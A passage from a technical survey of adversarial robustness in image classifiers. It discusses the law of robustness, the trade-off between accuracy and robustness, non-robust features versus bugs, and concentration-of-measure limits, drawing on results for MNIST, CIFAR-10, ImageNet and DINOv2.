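- The weights are not enormous. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with huge weights that break the law.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which is the property that smooth functions are nearly constant on almost all inputs. High-dimensional bell-shaped clouds and spheres have it, but nobody has shown that photographs do.

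*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law, up to one logarithmic factor, however large their weights are. Dropping the isoperimetry assumption changes the bound more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) obtains a bound of √(n/p) without it. This bound lacks the factor d, so it doesn't prove that smoothness needs d times as many parameters as fitting.

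The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all class scores by ten multiplies the constant by ten without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. The paper proves that, for classifiers that fit noisy data, this distance is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)) when d is large. The average distance is closer to robust accuracy than the Lipschitz constant is, and a large distance again requires about nd parameters.

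### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments in which Mądry's group adversarially trained MNIST networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 digits of 784 pixels each, nd is 47 million, far more parameters than these networks needed. But digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could, so their effective dimension is lower. If it is between 15 and 150, the law gives one to ten million parameters, which overlaps with the upper part of the measured range.

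Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative" for several reasons. The law is about training error and ℓ2 smoothness, while the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images under an ℓ∞ budget. The noise level of MNIST is also a guess, and the range of effective dimensions spans a factor of ten, which makes agreement easier.

For ImageNet they estimated that good robust models would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ for the robust networks of the time. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. The estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. Other reasonable choices give very different results:

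| Training images | Effective dimension | Parameters (nd) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.2 million | 2,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 1.2 million | 40 | 48 million |

The dimension of 40 comes from a study that Bubeck and Sellke cite, although they note that the effective dimension for their theorem could be larger. The smaller image count is for the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which most robustness tests use. The lowest estimate is about the size of the ResNet-101 described earlier, which was the least robust of the four ImageNet networks that Reznik's group tested. We therefore can't tell from the law whether today's ImageNet networks are too small.

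### Why a large enough network can still be fragile

The law puts a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Adding parameters lowers that limit but doesn't guarantee that a network will reach it. For example, adding a billion unused weights to a fragile classifier would lower the limit enough to allow a much smoother function, but the classifier would still make the same mistakes.

Real networks with the same number of training examples (n), input dimension (d) and number of parameters (p) can also differ in robustness. Mądry's group trained two such networks on MNIST, one normally and one adversarially, and only the adversarially trained network resists attack, because the training objectives differed.

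A smooth function with enough parameters may fit the training data perfectly and still be useless on new images. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a function to prove that about nd parameters are enough. It stores every training point, outputs the right label near each one, and fades to zero further away. In their setting, almost every new point is too far from all the stored ones, so the function outputs zero. In a related result, More and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth function that fits label noise must do worse on attacked test data than on attacked training data.

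Experiments on network width are at least consistent with the law. When von Berg and colleagues tested networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, inputs to wider networks had to be moved farther, on average, before the prediction changed. Test accuracy rose in a similar way, so the wider networks may simply have been better classifiers.

Bartoldson's results show that robustness depends on more than network size. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the previous record holder, with 267 million, had reached 70.69%. The smaller network was trained on more images. Under the law, a network of a given size is harder to make smooth when there are more examples, but here more examples helped. The two findings are compatible because the law applies only to networks that fit noise in their training data, and networks trained on most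 of their images only once or twice have little opportunity to do that.

### Large pretrained models

The widest comparison of data and size seems to favour large networks. Zimmerli and colleagues attacked 36 vision models. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for those with ten times as many parameters. Because larger models usually also have more training data, the group fitted both factors together. In that fit, ten times the data lowered the rate by only 0.5 points, and ten times the parameters by 12.5. The lowest success rate, 10.3%, was for the largest version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, less than a hundredth of what some other models used.

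These attacks changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the picture, pasted in objects or replaced photographs with artistic renditions, but none used gradients. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran gradient-based attacks on three sizes of DINOv2 at a budget of 3/255. The task was to find photographs of the same building, scored from 0 to 100. SIA is an attack designed to still work after the image is processed. The last column gives scores with a defence added that reduces each colour channel to three levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

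| Parameters | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 84.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 72.0 |
| 86 million | 88.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 82.8 |
| 300 million | 88.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 88.9 |

Without the defence, all three networks failed almost completely. The group tested attacks on a classification task only against the smallest network, whose accuracy fell from 94.9% to 0%. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) covers four sizes of DINOv2, including the largest, and describes the model as extremely vulnerable even to attacks not aimed at any particular task.

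The two sets of results measure different things. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov et al., 2025) points out that learning without labels makes networks more resistant to ordinary image corruptions, but did not make DINO, the first model in the family, any safer against adversarial examples than networks trained with labels. Ordinary corruptions are chosen without regard to a network's weaknesses, while PGD searches for them. A larger network can therefore handle more kinds of unusual images and still have an adversarial example within 3/255 of nearly every one.

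The larger networks did better with the defence, but the attacker in the table did not know about the defence. Belousov and colleagues report attacks adapted to it only for the smallest network, so the 88.9 is not a reliable estimate of robustness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares the same three sizes in a defended system that detects product defects, and there the smallest network did best. Its lead grew under PGD at 8/255, possibly because small changes to the image grow as they pass through more layers.

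## Whether robustness costs accuracy, and the role of non-robust features

Adversarial training tends to reduce clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several budgets. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, 89.6% after adversarial training at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only two points at a budget of 0.3 and did not fall at 0.1. To explain the loss, the group built a toy model in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

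### A data model in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In this data model, a fair coin sets the class y to +1 or −1, and each example has d + 1 input numbers:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features equals ηy plus random noise, where η is a small number and the noise has a normal distribution with spread 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the class with probability Φ(η√d) = Φ(3), or about 99.9%.

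An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of a classifier that averages the weak features then falls to Φ(−3), or about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so this attacker can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% of examples right with or without the attack.

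Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ can have robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

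The 99% case shows how the proof works. In 5% of clean examples, the strong feature points to the wrong class and conflicts with the weak features, which come from the right one. A classifier that makes at most 1% errors must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would in a clean example of the wrong class, so they conflict with the strong feature in 95% of examples. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the clean ones, so it again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. Following them is now a mistake, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95% right.

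More training data would not help, because the theorem covers even the best possible classifier. The theorem requires p to be below 1, since a perfect strong feature would give perfect accuracy and robustness. It also requires an attacker who can reverse the weak features, although a budget of η is already enough to centre them on zero, which makes them useless and limits robust accuracy to 95%. There must also be no other robust feature that could correctly classify the 5% of examples in which the strong feature is wrong.

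The group tested the model on a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. As the model predicts, adversarial training at a budget of 0.2 removed the weight from every pixel whose correlation with the class was below a threshold. On the training digits, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 13.7% to 76.1%. The published test figures can't all be right, because they give the adversarially trained classifier higher accuracy under attack than without it. Ordinary training on only the few most strongly correlated pixels made the classifier more robust than adversarial training did. The mechanism therefore carries over to a linear classifier on real digits, but deep networks on photographs are a much harder case.

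### How far apart the classes are in real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images do not meet the theorem's conditions. If any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image within r of its own class and more than r from every other.

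The group measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in four datasets. A robust classifier of this kind needs these distances to be at least twice the perturbation budget. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, consists of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad animal classes.

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image |
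|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every dataset passes once Yang and colleagues set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample from the Tsipras group's data model would also show widely separated classes. With 10,000 weak features and a sample of 50,000, noise would almost certainly make any two examples of opposite classes differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.12. Yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on this data model. Large distances within a sample guarantee that a robust classifier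 exists for that sample, since it could memorise the class of each point, but they do not guarantee one for new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not prove perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. But examples close to another class would be just as rare in a sample from the data model.

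Human vision is a better argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that people are both when the perturbations are imperceptible. Given the human errors that Bartoldson's group found on CIFAR-10, a classifier that makes no mistakes under perturbations of up to 8/255 may not exist, but one much better than today's probably does.

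Even if a robust classifier exists, a network may be unable to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but learning a robust one, which also exists, takes an exponential amount of data. On datasets such as CIFAR-10, the paper found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. The sample-size theorem of Schmidt's group also linked robust accuracy to the amount of training data, but it did not address the loss of clean accuracy.

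### A trade-off caused by too few examples

Raghunathan and colleagues explain how adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. In their example, the correct output is a linear function of three inputs, x₁ + x₃, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner always returns the smallest weights that fit its training examples.

From the single example (0, 0, 1) with output 1, the model learns the weights (0, 0, 1). Only the weight on x₁ is wrong, as it should be 1. If we add a second, correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with output 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 1). The weight on x₁ is now closer to correct, but the weight on x₂, which should be 0, has risen to ½. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero with variances of 1 and 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5.

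Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples (the attacked images). A large network can fit these in many ways, and the one it finds may make it less accurate on other inputs. With enough examples in every direction, only the correct weights would fit, and the loss of accuracy would disappear.

The two explanations differ on whether more training data shrinks the trade-off. In the model of Tsipras's group, the trade-off remains however many examples there are. Raghunathan's group expect it to shrink as the training set grows, and found that it does on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, most clearly on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples and began to reduce it only as the training set grew. These findings are compatible if the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks. Min and colleagues, whom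 Raghunathan's group cite, proved that this happens in a simplified setting with small perturbations.

Extra data gives a more direct test. Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the self-training method from Carmon's group. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary networks reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Much of the original gap was therefore avoidable, but the experiment can't show whether the rest is.

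Better training can also help. Yang's group added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to a robust training method on SVHN. Clean accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 58.1% to 63.2%. Since both improved, the network trained without dropout had not reached a point where raising one must lower the other.

### The accuracy gap in current classifiers

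The most robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architecture, or a similar one if no figure was available for the same one. The last column compares the most robust network in each group with the most accurate ordinary network, whatever its architecture.

| Pictures and budget | Average loss, same or similar architecture | Average loss, same architecture only | Loss of the most robust network against the best ordinary one |
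|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 12.2 points |

As in the toy model, nearly all of these robust networks have lower clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. Bunzel found only two that were more accurate, each by about 0.4 points. The size of the loss varies far too much for one toy model to predict. At the same perturbation budget, it is about twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

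The gap has also narrowed. The robust ImageNet networks from 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary network then. By 2024 the average was 77.4% and the gap was just under 14 points. The photographs did not change, so a large part of the 2019 gap must have come from the networks and their training. Of the 30 robust ImageNet networks, 29 used no extra training data. The adversarially trained CLIP from Wang's group, which trained on a huge collection, scored 1.8 points below OpenAI's version on clean images. The two CLIP networks also differed in other parts of their training, but we would expect a gap this small if limited data causes most of the loss in accuracy.

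Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of clean images the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across a decision boundary. For the leading CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the robust error of 24.7% consists of 6.4% natural error and 18.3% boundary error. The TRADES training method has a setting that controls how much weight to give each part.

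How much clean accuracy a model loses for extra robustness depends on the dataset. Yang and colleagues raised the weight that TRADES puts on boundary error from 1 to 6. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack by 4.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. On Restricted ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy under attack by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4.

Results from 2026 are still mixed. The defence in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) makes networks more robust but reduces clean accuracy somewhat. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These gains are relative to other adversarially trained networks, however, so they do not show that networks can be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

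### Non-robust features and the mislabelled images

The weak features in the data model are useful on clean examples, but an attacker can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain such patterns and that classifiers are fragile because they learn them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

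The toy model consists of two Gaussian distributions whose standard deviation can vary by direction. For example, suppose an input has two numbers, the first with mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1, where y is the class label (±1). The second number is the better predictor because its mean is twice its standard deviation, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 can flip the sign of that mean. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20.

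| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers, weights 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| First number only | 84.1% | 75.8% |

Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training in this model acts as if every direction had a larger variance. The change matters most where the variance was small, so the second number, which had a small variance, loses most of its weight. Prach and Lampert found something similar in real images, where directions with little variation help ordinary classifiers but not robust ones.

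Non-robust features do not always force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas's group also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for a two-layer convolutional network. When robust features are rare and non-robust ones are common, ordinary training learns mainly the non-robust ones, and adversarial training shifts learning toward the robust ones. The paper supports the theory with experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

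The best evidence that non-robust features exist in photographs comes from an experiment with mislabelled images:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and find a small perturbation that makes the network predict it.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A person would see a dog with the label "frog".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

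| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. When the target class is random, small traces of robust features may leak into the perturbations and account for some of the accuracy, as Goh showed in a comment on the paper. Such leakage is less of a concern when the target is always the next class. Every training image that looks like a dog is then labeled "frog", so a network that relied on the features people see would classify test dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs.

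The mislabelled images are much stronger evidence than the toy model could provide, because they show directly that real photographs contain useful non-robust features. They also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and the architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

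### Attacks that leave other networks unaffected

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples do not need non-robust features. The attack takes an image x of class y and pushes a network f towards a wrong class t, while keeping ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ correct. It does this by minimising

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \text{average of } L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

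All eleven were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran then tried the adversarial examples on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network into the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |

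If the perturbations contained patterns that generally predict the target class, they should have affected the new network too. Other networks trained on perturbations from Nakkiran's attack also learned almost nothing about the target class. In the next-class version of the mislabelling experiment, a network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% of unaltered test images correctly. A network trained on images from Nakkiran's attack got only 2.5% right and gave the next class in the list for 75.9%, because it had learned to recognise the visible object and attach the wrong label.

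Nakkiran also built a toy dataset of all-black and all-white pictures, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand very large perturbations on this dataset, and no direction in the data is inherently fragile. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 pictures until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, failed on nearly all test pictures after a perturbation of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust. The fragility came from fitting noise, as in the law of robustness.

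Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from non-robust features, and a footnote in their paper says so. Their main claim was that fixing bugs will not make a classifier robust while it still learns non-robust features. That claim still stands, but a network could also ignore every non-robust feature and remain fragile. The mislabelled images show that non-robust features are enough to produce adversarial examples, and Nakkiran's attack shows that they are not necessary. Neither experiment measures how much of a network's fragility comes from non-robust features and how much from bugs, and there are other possible causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), for instance, points to superposition instead.

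### How common each kind is, and what non-robust features are good for

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to estimate what share of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and SVHN come from non-robust features and what share come from bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights and measured how much an adversarial example changed the four networks' average output. They counted a large change as evidence of a non-robust feature and little or no change as evidence of a bug.

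At small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs, but most attacks at larger budgets used non-robust features. What causes adversarial examples therefore depends partly on the budget. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs at small budgets. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed a budget of about 32/255, four times the usual one, to substantially change the features these networks used.

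The method assumes that whatever the networks share comes from the data. But all five have the same architecture and training, so the method would also count a flaw in that design as a feature. A separate check by Crawford's group makes the distinction more convincing. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong class, while 86% of examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

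Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset meant to contain only the features of an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a robust classifier. When Crawford's group later repeated this on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images. They found that the dataset still contained non-robust features, so filtering images this way does not replace adversarial training at that budget.

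The usefulness of non-robust features also depends on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one dataset from robust features and another from non-robust features. They trained networks on each dataset with labels and with three methods that don't need them: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original pictures.

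| Dataset | Robust features, worst of the four methods | Non-robust features, worst of the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Non-robust features worked much better when the network learned from labels, with a ratio of 0.65 on Tiny ImageNet. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture.

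Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular training method and not real features of images. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Encoding a faint pattern that barely changes the picture does little to help a network fill in missing patches, even if the pattern predicts the class well. The mislabelled images still show that such patterns help classify ordinary photographs, but a network may learn them only if it is trained to predict labels.

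## Whether fragility is unavoidable in high dimensions or produced by training

Fragility caused by non-robust features depends on what the training images contain. A more general explanation is that any classifier with high-dimensional inputs must have errors close to almost every input. Another is that robust classifiers exist, but ordinary training finds fragile ones. Each is provably true in some toy model, so choosing between them depends on which model's assumptions fit real images.

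### The geometric argument

The argument that fragility is unavoidable has two premises:

- Inputs fill a high-dimensional space in such a way that any set containing a noticeable share of them lies close to almost all the others.
- Every classifier gets a noticeable share of inputs wrong.

If both premises are true, almost every input lies close to an error. Mathematicians call the property in the first premise concentration of measure, and the simplest example is a sphere.

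Suppose points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. When n is large, its distribution is close to normal. Now suppose a classifier is wrong on a cap, the part of the sphere where the first coordinate exceeds some threshold, and the cap covers 1% of the surface. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is about 2.33/√n. A point on the equator, where the first coordinate is 0, is therefore about 2.33/√n from the cap, and half of all points are closer.

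| Dimensions | Share of the sphere in the cap | Distance from the equator to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 1.27 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 150,528 | 1% | 0.006 |

In three dimensions the cap is a small patch around a pole, but in 500 dimensions it reaches almost to the equator, near which most of the surface lies. A cap is the best case for the classifier, since no other error set of the same size is farther, on average, from points on the sphere.

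### Networks that separate two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell two concentric spheres apart. In 500 dimensions, points at distance 1 from the origin belong to one class and points at distance 1.3 to the other. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points.

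The group attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the same sphere after every step, so the true class can't change. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Because these errors lie on the sphere, they contradict a hypothesis behind several defences, that adversarial examples always lie outside the region that real data occupy. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

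The group also proved a general form of the cap calculation. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance d from a point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With one error in 10 million, the limit on the distance to the nearest error is 0.23, so the measured 0.18 is not far from the best possible. The group trained 60 networks, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and those whose error rates they could measure were all close to the limit. On this task, errors can be much farther away only if the network makes far fewer of them.

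But the theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a simple classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes none. A perturbation that stays on the sphere never changes its output, and any other perturbation must be at least 0.15 long to do so. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier, based on distances between sample points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther from everything. The classifier therefore assigns a new point to the inner sphere if many training points lie within slightly more than 1.41 of it.

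Whether a network learns such a solution depends on its training. Gilmer's group also used a simpler network whose units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. This network classifies every point correctly if all 500 coefficients of the ellipsoid lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on unlimited fresh data, all 500 fell in this range. After training on one million points, well over half were outside it, yet random testing still found no errors. For a typical point, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the point along only the directions whose coefficients are wrong.

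In another run, the group started this network from a perfect solution, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. Training reduced the average loss while the worst-case loss rose. So even on the spheres, training determines whether a network has errors at all, and geometry only determines how close those errors are to other points.

### How concentrated real images are

Images do not fill a sphere evenly, so the first premise needs testing. In a rough test on MNIST, Gilmer's group found the pattern along which digits vary most and imagined a classifier that is wrong on the 1% of digits where this pattern is strongest. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this error region is 6.59, compared with only 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% errors. An error region can be this far from the typical digit because digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary a lot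 along a few patterns and very little along most others.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method. They estimate the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of an error set containing at least a share α of all inputs:

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon) = \min_{P(E)\ge\alpha} P(E_\varepsilon)$$

If a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, then at least about half of all inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.10 of a misclassified one, however the classifier was trained.

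Nobody can search every possible error set, so for ℓ∞ budgets the group covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They then measured the share of test images within the budget of an error. For any set found this way, h is at most that share, apart from sampling error, but a better search might find a lower value.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, did find lower values. Their error sets contain all images on one side of a flat boundary, as in the test by Gilmer's group. They first checked the method on a toy distribution with a known answer, a bell-shaped cloud in 784 dimensions. With α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true value of h is 26.0%. The new method gave 26.4% and the box method 89.8%. The check favours the new method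 because a flat boundary is the best possible choice for this cloud, but it also shows that the box method can greatly overestimate h.

The table compares the constructed error sets with networks that Mądry's group had adversarially trained.

| Images and budget | Error set | Clean errors | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Boxes, 2019 | 1.35% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Flat boundary, 2021 | 1.25% | 1.75% |
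| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Trained network | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Boxes, 2019 | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Boxes, 2019 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Flat boundary, 2021 | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Trained network | 12.7% | 53.0% |

Geometry does not force every classifier with 12.7% clean errors on CIFAR-10 to fail on 53% of pictures under attack. If it did, every error set containing at least 12.7% of pictures would be within the attack budget of at least 53% of pictures, but the 2019 method found a larger set that is within the budget of only 29%. By the 2021 figures, geometry accounts for roughly one extra percentage point of error under attack when the clean error is about 5%, so almost all of the network's additional errors must have another cause.

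The MNIST figures also show how a weak estimate can mislead. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the network was nearly as robust as possible because its 10.7% was close to the estimated geometric limit of 8.3%. A later estimate put the limit at 1.75%, so the network's figure no longer supported that conclusion.

These error sets do not come from trained classifiers. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) argue that they are unrealistic, because building a classifier with exactly those errors would require knowing the correct class of every image, and such a classifier may be impossible to learn. In the two-cloud model, for example, the error set hardest to reach lies at the far end of one cloud, where any sensible classifier would be right. Real classifiers tend to be wrong about ambiguous images.

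Zhang and Evans therefore considered only error sets with enough ambiguous pictures. They gave each CIFAR-10 test picture a score between 0, meaning that all human labellers agree with its official label, and 2, meaning that they all choose the same other class. The average score was below 0.1 across the test set, but between 0.17 and 0.23 among the errors of leading robust networks. For classifiers that get at least 8% of unperturbed pictures wrong, and perturbations of up to 8/255, requiring an average score of at least 0.17 in the error set lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%.

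The current RobustBench leader, at 75.28%, has closed more than half of that gap. The 82% ceiling is tentative because it depends on future classifiers being wrong about equally ambiguous pictures, and a better search could raise it. Even under this stricter estimate, geometry does not explain why ordinary networks score about 0% at the same perturbation budget.

### Geometric limits for perfect classifiers

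Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of the argument that does not need the second premise. It applies even to a classifier with no errors on clean inputs, because it counts any nearby change of prediction as an adversarial example. Inputs are images with n values between 0 and 1, so they lie in an n-dimensional cube. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. An input from that class is then misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε with a probability of at least

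$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

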